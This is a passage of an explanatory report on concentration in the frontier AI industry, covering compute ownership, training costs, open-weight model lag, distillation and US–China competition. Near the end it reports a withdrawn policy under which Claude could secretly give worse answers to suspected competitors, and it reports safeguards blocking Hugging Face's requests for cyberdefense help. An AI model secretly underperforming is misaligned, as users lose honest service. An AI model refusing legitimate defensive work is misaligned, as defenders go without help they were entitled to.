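The leading models also change much faster than the leading companies. In the data from Borri and colleagues, on average 35 percent of the ten models with the highest spending were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80 percent of the top ten developers. Much of the turnover among models may therefore come from companies replacing their own products.

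Businesses sometimes quickly change which AI developers they pay. Ramp, which handles payments for mostly American firms, tracks the share of its customers that pay each developer. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time, with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3 (The Decoder, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*). By October, Anthropic was at 44.8 percent and OpenAI at 40.6. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had reached 6.3 percent after gaining 2.2 points in a month (Ramp, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

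These shares give equal weight to a firm that spends $20 and one that spends $20 million, but 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If a few of those big spenders switched to other providers, the revenue shares could change within months. SpaceXAI, however, is one of the five developers with the most compute.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

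The five largest hyperscalers held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, so by that measure OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they depend on.

These are estimates, since the companies rarely disclose their purchases. Epoch AI starts from what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers, adds analysts' figures and checks the result against what the hyperscalers spend on equipment. Google and Amazon also own chips they designed themselves, which helps explain why the five own 71 percent of all compute but provide only a little over half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. The figures exclude chips smuggled into China.

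Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta had about a tenth. The five hyperscalers together contribute roughly 1,150 to 1,500 points to the index, depending on how compute is split among the other three. This is close to Akimitsu's score of 1,410 for cloud revenue, so the weakness of that proxy probably did not distort the result much. Five companies can therefore own nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute without reaching the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

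The developers' share of use is smaller. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, make it possible to check this. They express compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it:

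| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but new chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it is six months, 12 million were running and the share is 51 percent. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five used less than half, especially as the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have wide ranges.

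The rest of the world's compute runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. Companies also use much of it to choose what people see online. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements. Google rents about half of its AI compute to cloud customers or uses it to serve them.

Scoring owners and users separately also misses the ties between them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and points out that a company can be both another's supplier and its customer. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for compute from SpaceX, whose models compete with Anthropic's.

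The two largest model companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, may soon hold a much larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI calculated that if the two companies started with 20 percent of the total and their share kept growing by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, since chip factories might not keep up, but OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

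## Why do so few companies train the strongest models?

A frontier developer spends billions of dollars on a model before any customer pays for it, then has to do the same for the next one. Only a company with many customers or very patient investors can keep this up. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine the economics in detail and describe fierce competition among developers, but also several forces that could reduce their number. They wrote when generative AI was still a tiny industry, with estimated sales of $3 billion in 2023. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, ahead of its public share offering, is a better source for today's costs.

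### Fixed costs, scale and scope

Pre-training is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people or a billion later use the model. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost. Running it is a variable cost, which rises with every request but is low by comparison. This creates economies of scale, which give developers with more customers an advantage. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $20 a year to run for each customer. To break even in a year, a developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $1,020, while one with a billion customers has to charge only $30.

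Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) draws these figures from the prospectus and estimates the amount for training and research, which is a minimum:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
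| Compute for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving customers | 12% | 85% |

Revenue grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled. Scale may not explain all of the difference, because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand, which probably held down its serving costs. The company warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

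Developers also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly, because each model soon falls behind. Korinek and Vipra cite research showing that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. Companies risk this money partly because of scaling laws, statistical patterns that predict how much a model will improve with more training compute.

A general-purpose model also has economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, check computer code and plan a holiday. A company that trained a model only for planning holidays would have to recover the whole cost from travellers. Adapting another company's model is usually cheaper, and a hospital, for example, can do this using its own treatment records.

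These costs keep out companies that lack capital, but a well-funded company may still be able to enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a popular ranking. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. The amount needed has since grown much larger. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion on its Tennessee data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language report on the technology giants' results, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

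### Feedback loops and scarce staff

Early success makes the next model easier to afford. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and their payments finance more compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's total compute bill was twice its revenue, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later, its revenue was almost twice its compute bill.

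User data seems to give the leaders a weaker advantage. Developers can train on conversations with users, but Korinek and Vipra say that this is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can even favour a lagging firm, if each additional batch helps much less than the one before. ChatGPT users also benefit little when other people join, unlike users of a social network. Many people do stay with the product they already know, which helps the leaders. Korinek and Vipra also expect developers with better internal models to build the next ones faster, which could result from automating AI R&D.

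Newcomers can have more trouble than established companies getting training data. Google and Meta train models on material from their own platforms, while companies without such platforms find more and more websites closed to them. By 2024, 79 percent of American news sites blocked the software that OpenAI used to collect text. Developers can replace some of this text with model-generated text, but generating it takes compute, which newcomers also lack.

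Skilled researchers tend to join companies with plenty of chips, because they need compute to test their ideas. Newcomers therefore have to offer more money to hire them away from the leaders. Higher pay does little to increase the number of skilled researchers in the short run, because the expertise takes years to acquire.

Large companies can also take over a start-up's staff without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's employees, including its co-founders, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals. However, a large staff is probably less essential than a large supply of chips, since DeepSeek built competitive models with far fewer people than Anthropic has.

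### How many developers can survive?

When the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. But the market is growing too, and they think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

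A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose that all developers are equally good and divide the industry's gross profit equally. Gross profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Each developer also has to pay the same fixed cost every year to stay at the frontier. The number that can survive is then:

N = total gross profit ÷ fixed cost per developer, rounded down

If developers split a total gross profit of $100 billion equally and each has a fixed cost of $20 billion, five can survive. With a sixth, each would receive less than $17 billion and lose money. If total gross profit doubles to $200 billion but the fixed cost triples to $60 billion, only three can survive. If both had doubled, there would still be five. These numbers are illustrative, but in this model the market supports fewer developers whenever the fixed cost grows faster than total gross profit.

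Real developers are not equal. If one took half of the original $100 billion, the remaining $50 billion would support only two others, so three would survive instead of five.

Total profit also depends on how hard developers compete. If customers see no difference between models, developers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the models, and nothing is left to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024. By July 2026, developers were offering discounts of up to 75 percent, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*. The article describes such a price war as a bet that the survivors will later earn monopoly profits.

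Investors who believe in that bet can fund a loss-making developer for years, and Google or Meta can pay for AI models with advertising revenue. The economic model omits both possibilities, as well as followers that save money by learning from the leaders through open-weight models or distillation.

Treating the fixed cost as given may be the most important simplification, because developers partly choose it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left after paying for customer service delivery, marketing and partners' fees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same period, so research and other costs came to roughly $11.4 billion. Anthropic could have made a profit by spending less on research, but it would have risked falling behind.

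The cost of staying at the frontier depends on how much the richest competitors spend. They can spend more when profits rise, so a growing market doesn't necessarily support more developers.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Companies that work at several layers of the AI stack have further advantages. When a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer are separate firms, each adds its own profit margin. A vertically integrated company does all three jobs itself, so it doesn't pay the margins in between. It also avoids the risk that a supplier will raise prices once its systems depend on that supplier's chips.

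Korinek and Vipra accept that these savings can benefit customers, but warn that an integrated company can also deny its rivals chips, data or access to users. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models.

Anthropic's relationships with its suppliers are even more complicated. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google have invested in the company. Those two and Microsoft sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it. But Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms.

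*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the investments can also make the boom look stronger than it is. A cloud company buys a stake in a developer, the developer spends money on that company's cloud, and the cloud company reports the payments as revenue. If the developer's valuation then rises, the cloud company also reports a profit on its stake without selling any of it. Such gains on its stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

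Nvidia has similar ties to its customers. In the Los Angeles Times (2026), the law professor Nikolas Guggenberger writes that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, guaranteed $105 billion for developing that company's data centers, and still intended to invest $10 billion in Anthropic. If OpenAI could not pay for the data centers, Nvidia could lose a customer and the money it had guaranteed.

Sharma argues that such deals tie the most promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace. The deals may have made these developers less independent, but they may also have increased the number of developers at the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic might not have raised enough money without them.

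The technology giants now spend so much that few other investors could replace them. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital expenditure, such as chips and buildings, in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October, four companies alone expected to exceed that forecast, spending $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion.

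Even these companies are now spending more than they take in. Finance.ua, relaying figures from the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after operating costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later. Meta announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell AI chips.

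So many financial ties make the industry sensitive to trouble at one firm or with one person. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after revelations about his private life that also raised national security concerns. Nvidia lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value. Guggenberger argues that one executive's mistakes should not be able to stall an industry. He also argues that five people effectively control frontier AI development: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

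That list leaves out every Chinese developer. The fall in Nvidia's share price is also evidence that investors were alarmed, not that the supply of chips was interrupted. A lower share price could still affect OpenAI and Anthropic if it made Nvidia less able or willing to finance its customers.

### Would a bust help the largest firms?

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a loss of investor confidence in AI could leave the market more concentrated. A bust like those that followed the American railroad boom could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

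Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American data centers will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. By comparison, the United States spent 2.24 percent of GDP a year on railroads between 1870 and 1890. Overinvestment in railroads contributed to financial panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896.

A developer that has promised to buy compute years in advance is vulnerable if it has no other large business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade. About 80 percent was payable whether or not it used the capacity, so Anthropic would still owe most of the money if its revenue stalled. A later estimate of up to $807 billion includes both firm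 commitments and possible spending, and the public filing does not disclose the total. Google could fall back on advertising and Microsoft on office software, and either might then buy a struggling developer cheaply.

But a bust would hurt the giants too. They would lose some of their biggest cloud customers, and their stakes in those customers would fall in value. Microsoft looks best placed to withstand one, since it was the only one of the four biggest spenders with cash left over in the third quarter. Newcomers might also find it easier to rent chips. Marciniak points out that the telecommunications and internet boom of the late 1990s left behind useful infrastructure even though investors had overvalued it.

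Asad Ramzanali, who studies technology policy at Vanderbilt University, sees a possible crash as an opportunity for reform. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he urged lawmakers to prepare their response in advance. His view is compatible with Wheeler's warning, since both expect the outcome to depend on what the government does.

Some arguments for expecting a bust have weakened. In April 2026, Ramzanali contrasted a forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with AI revenue in the tens of billions, but generative AI revenue has since approached $200 billion a year. Persuasion claimed in July that AI companies lose money on nearly all their users, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 85 percent margin after serving costs. Future commitments are more worrying. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost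 an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.

### Why agents may be harder to leave than chatbots

People can switch between chatbots by opening another website, which limits how much any developer can charge them. This may change with personal AI agents, which act for their users by, for example, buying products, sending emails or booking a table. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have all offered one to the public.

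An agent becomes more useful as it learns its user's habits and gains access to their bank, calendar, email and social media. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that this makes an agent much harder to leave than a simple chatbot. Someone who switches has to teach the new agent their preferences and reconnect all those accounts, and some shops may only work with the old one. A rival's model would have to be much better to be worth switching to.

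Companies that already own popular products have a head start in getting people to use their AI agents. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that feed or promote their company's assistant. A start-up with a better model could still lose if it had no access to its customers' phones and inboxes.

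Agents could also bring back the network effects that chatbots mostly lack. Merchants would have good reason to work with the agents that have the most users, which would make those agents more useful and give the companies behind them a steadier income for training models.

So far, this is a forecast based on the history of search engines and social networks. Colville and von Thun draw on the same report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Neither article gives figures on how often people switch agents, and von Thun acknowledges that the market is still competitive.

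### Four possible markets

Whether a few companies will keep control of the strongest models depends on how much their models differ and how much it costs to build a competitive one. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, combines these two uncertainties into four scenarios:

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
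| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers |

In the Generic AI scenario, models resemble medicines whose patents have expired. Signs of it would include newcomers matching the best models on modest budgets, and many companies selling access for little more than it costs to run the models. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, which Gahntz names after a type of crude oil, prices would also be close to running costs, but small developers would drop out because they could not afford to train the next model.

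In Specialized Frontiers, manufacturers or hospitals would pay more for a specialist model than for the best general one, and different companies would lead in different fields for years. In Big AI, customers would keep paying a large premium for the strongest general models, while the cost of matching those models continued to rise.

The current market has features of more than one scenario. Anthropic's high margin and the growth in spending suggest Big AI, while the steep discounts are closer to Brent Crude AI. Specialized Frontiers has less evidence behind it because, according to Persuasion, rivals quickly copy any profitable use, such as coding. The market may also stay split between routine and high-stakes work, as it already is on OpenRouter.

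Gahntz argues that only one of the four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the valuations of the frontier developers, but that chip and compute providers win in all four. These providers would probably remain hard to replace, but they might still not earn a good return. If training and running models became very cheap, cloud companies that had spent more than $700 billion in a year could have far more capacity than they could profitably rent out, unless people used AI much more.

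## How quickly does capability spread beyond the leading developers?

Open-weight models now match the best closed models of roughly two to ten months earlier, depending on the tests used. A frontier developer therefore rarely keeps an ability to itself for long. It can still stay ahead, because its models improve in the meantime and most people who download a rival's open weights don't have the chips to run them.

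### How know-how gets out

Developers keep many details secret, but they have published the general methods behind much of the recent progress. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major laboratory was by then publishing research on letting models use more compute while they answer. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. A successful product also shows competitors which of many published ideas is worth pursuing.

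Some published methods make training cheaper. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes those used for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek also trained it with less precise arithmetic, which reduces the load on the hardware. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 took less than a sixth of the compute of the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and scored higher on a combined index of capability. But the leading developers can use the same methods and put the savings into a better model.

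Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. In 2023, a group left Meta for the French start-up Mistral. That December, Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B, which Cloutier and colleagues credit with bringing open models closer to GPT-4's level.

Open-weight releases let a university or start-up skip pre-training. Customers who pay for access to a model get only its answers, but a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a method called distillation.

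### What distillation can copy

A developer distils a model by collecting its answers to many prompts and training a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. They can also train the student on the probability the stronger model gave each possible next word, which carries more information than the finished text. An outsider with paid access usually sees only the text, and often not the model's full reasoning.

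The student model learns best what the examples cover. Style, format and solutions to common types of problem are fairly easy to copy because they recur in many answers. The student can also learn methods of reasoning if the answers show the steps. Obscure facts are harder to learn because each one has to appear in some example.

Long tasks are also difficult because the examples mostly show a capable model working without serious mistakes. A student model that goes wrong early can end up in a situation that no example covered, and each new mistake takes it further off course. Learning to recover usually requires practice on real tasks, which takes additional compute.

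Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a pattern that partly fits this account. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open-weight models were close to closed ones in coding, following instructions and general knowledge, but did worse at reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex tasks for agents. The comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the open models' performance, and those models could have acquired their general knowledge in pre-training.

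Developers who object to distillation usually accuse the copier of breaking their terms of service, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by research firm RedMonk. Copyright would be a less certain basis because lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights. In July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted at sanctions, making distillation part of the debate over how far ahead the United States is.

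### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026, when it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

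By December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure. By then, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average lag to six months.

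Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Leading developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. Scores on public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, either because its developer deliberately prepared it for them or because the questions ended up in its training data.

*How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one.

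The method may account for some of those months. A new open model can cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before, and each counts towards the average. But this applies to both public and private tests, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The way models are hosted may also distort results, especially on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the originals.

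Kimi K3's results varied widely between tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results when it announced the model in July, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, but @IT reports that it was only tenth on the Vals Index v2, which is closer to practical work with agents. Cloutier and colleagues gave K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

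Governments are particularly interested in models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. In the same range of tests in 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Barry later measured the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

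| Source | Published in 2026 | Basis of comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | One general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI | May | Index of many benchmarks, daily average | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
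| AISI | July | Cyberattack tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber skills index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between leading developers and others widens and narrows in cycles. A frontier developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, and then others work out how. Open models took about eight and a half months to match o1, the first reasoning model, and less than five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of agents. From these cases and an earlier one, they conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

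Three eras are a small basis for inferring a trend, especially since Cloutier and colleagues chose when each began and which tests defined it. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a line through past results and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, but warned that this projection relied on a single benchmark. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

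Another extrapolation uses models' time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Mozilla's estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind in September. Their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would be ahead within about a year. But a developer that learns from the leaders' products has less to copy as it catches up, so closing the gap quickly doesn't imply that it will overtake them. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

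### Why falling prices may not mean smaller bills

Competition from open-weight models helps explain the nearly 80 percent fall in the OECD's price index. According to Business Standard, GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced other companies to cut prices in 2024.

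The OECD cautions that the price per token is different from the cost of completing a task. An agent works through many steps, rereads documents and checks its results, so it can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If token prices fall by 80 percent but a customer replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens, the bill is twenty times as high.

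In AISI's tests, one simulated attack on a company network could use 100 million tokens. At list prices, that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network, so these figures are not prices for the same result. On short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

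### What a downloaded model still needs

On an index that Mozilla used to compare models, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader. The best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 behind. Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it and, according to Tom's Hardware, says that most who hold the model can't run it.

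In an August 2025 study listed in its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. People who want to use the best open model without waiting can pay a company to run it for them. One such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Customers can choose among many hosts instead of relying on one developer, but all the hosts need advanced chips. Akimitsu cites research arguing that calling models "open" hides this concentration in the underlying layers, such as chips.

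Licences can also limit what people do with weights they have downloaded. @IT reports that Moonshot attached stricter conditions to K3 than to its predecessor, K2. Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the full model.

Customers of closed models face tighter limits. Anthropic had a policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system, but reversed it after researchers objected. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski sees the policy as a step towards a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), only organisations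 Anthropic has verified and some of its business customers can use it.

Such limits can keep attackers from using a model, but they can also obstruct defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked its requests for help. @IT reports that the company used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

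All these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a gap of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

These delays can make a follower look much closer than it is. Suppose a leader finishes a model, waits 114 days and releases it, and a rival publishes an equally good one 64 days after that. The public gap is 64 days, but the real gap is 178 days if the rival published its model as soon as it was ready, or 148 days if it waited 30 days first. Public comparisons understate the gap whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

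The difference could become much larger if developers stopped releasing their best models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If developers did that, an open-weight model would eventually match the last frontier model they had released. Epoch AI's method would then show no gap, however far the internal models had advanced.

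Keeping a model internal also prevents distillation, because outsiders can't collect its answers, but they may still develop similar abilities on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's independent estimate of the lag, six to seven months, is not much longer.

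### Have open weights ended the leaders' advantage?

Grogan argued in March 2026 that open models had reached frontier performance, and that this showed pre-training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. The paper's main evidence is R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

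That comparison is weaker than it looks, because R1 matched o1, a model from 2024, while Amodei was predicting the cost of later and better models. An existing capability normally becomes much cheaper to reproduce while the next one gets more expensive. Kimi K3, which came closer to the frontier than most open models since R1, was also the largest open-weight model ever published when Moonshot announced it. The newsletter Interconnects attributes its success to scaling up known methods, which suggests that size still matters.

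Grogan's better argument is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Much of the improvement came from post-training, so a model can get better without a bigger pre-training run. But post-training and long reasoning also take compute, and Anthropic's heavy spending on research suggests that the leading developers expect staying ahead to be expensive.

Customer spending gives some support to both sides, because closed developers still receive most of the money but their share may be falling. They received 96 percent of spending on models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware. An estimate by Borri and colleagues implies a share of about 85 percent by April 2026. The two studies may count spending differently, but a decline is plausible because open models had become good enough for more kinds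 of work. @IT reports that RedMonk thinks open models became generally useful between April and July 2026, while closed models reached that level in November 2025.

Open-weight models have largely removed the leading developers' power to charge high prices for work that an older model can do. Customers still have good reason to pay more for the newest and hardest tasks. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on earlier ones. A lead of a few months can be worth tens of billions of dollars a year if a company keeps renewing it.

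Open-weight models also depend on companies willing to give away something expensive. Meta, which published its Llama models for years, kept its newer Muse Spark closed, and in November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Amazon did publish Ergo's weights on December 1, though Raschka put the model 175 days behind. RedMonk finds that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

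## How far ahead of China is the United States?

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what one measures. On an index of many benchmarks, the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. In blind comparisons, though, people only slightly prefer the American models. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI compute as China, but China may already process more than half of the world's tokens.

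### Benchmarks and government tests

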